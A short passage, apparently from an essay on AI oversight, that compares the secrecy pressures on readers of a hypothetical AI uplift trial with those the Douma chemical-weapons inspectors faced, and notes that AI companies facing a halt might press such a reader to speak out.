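Neither exercise would put a reader under the pressure he would feel if he believed his government was hiding a dangerous result, or stopping an industry because of a false one. The Douma inspectors worked under secrecy rules that had applied for two decades. A reader of an uplift trial would probably have more at stake than they did, and the people urging him to speak might include AI companies facing a halt.
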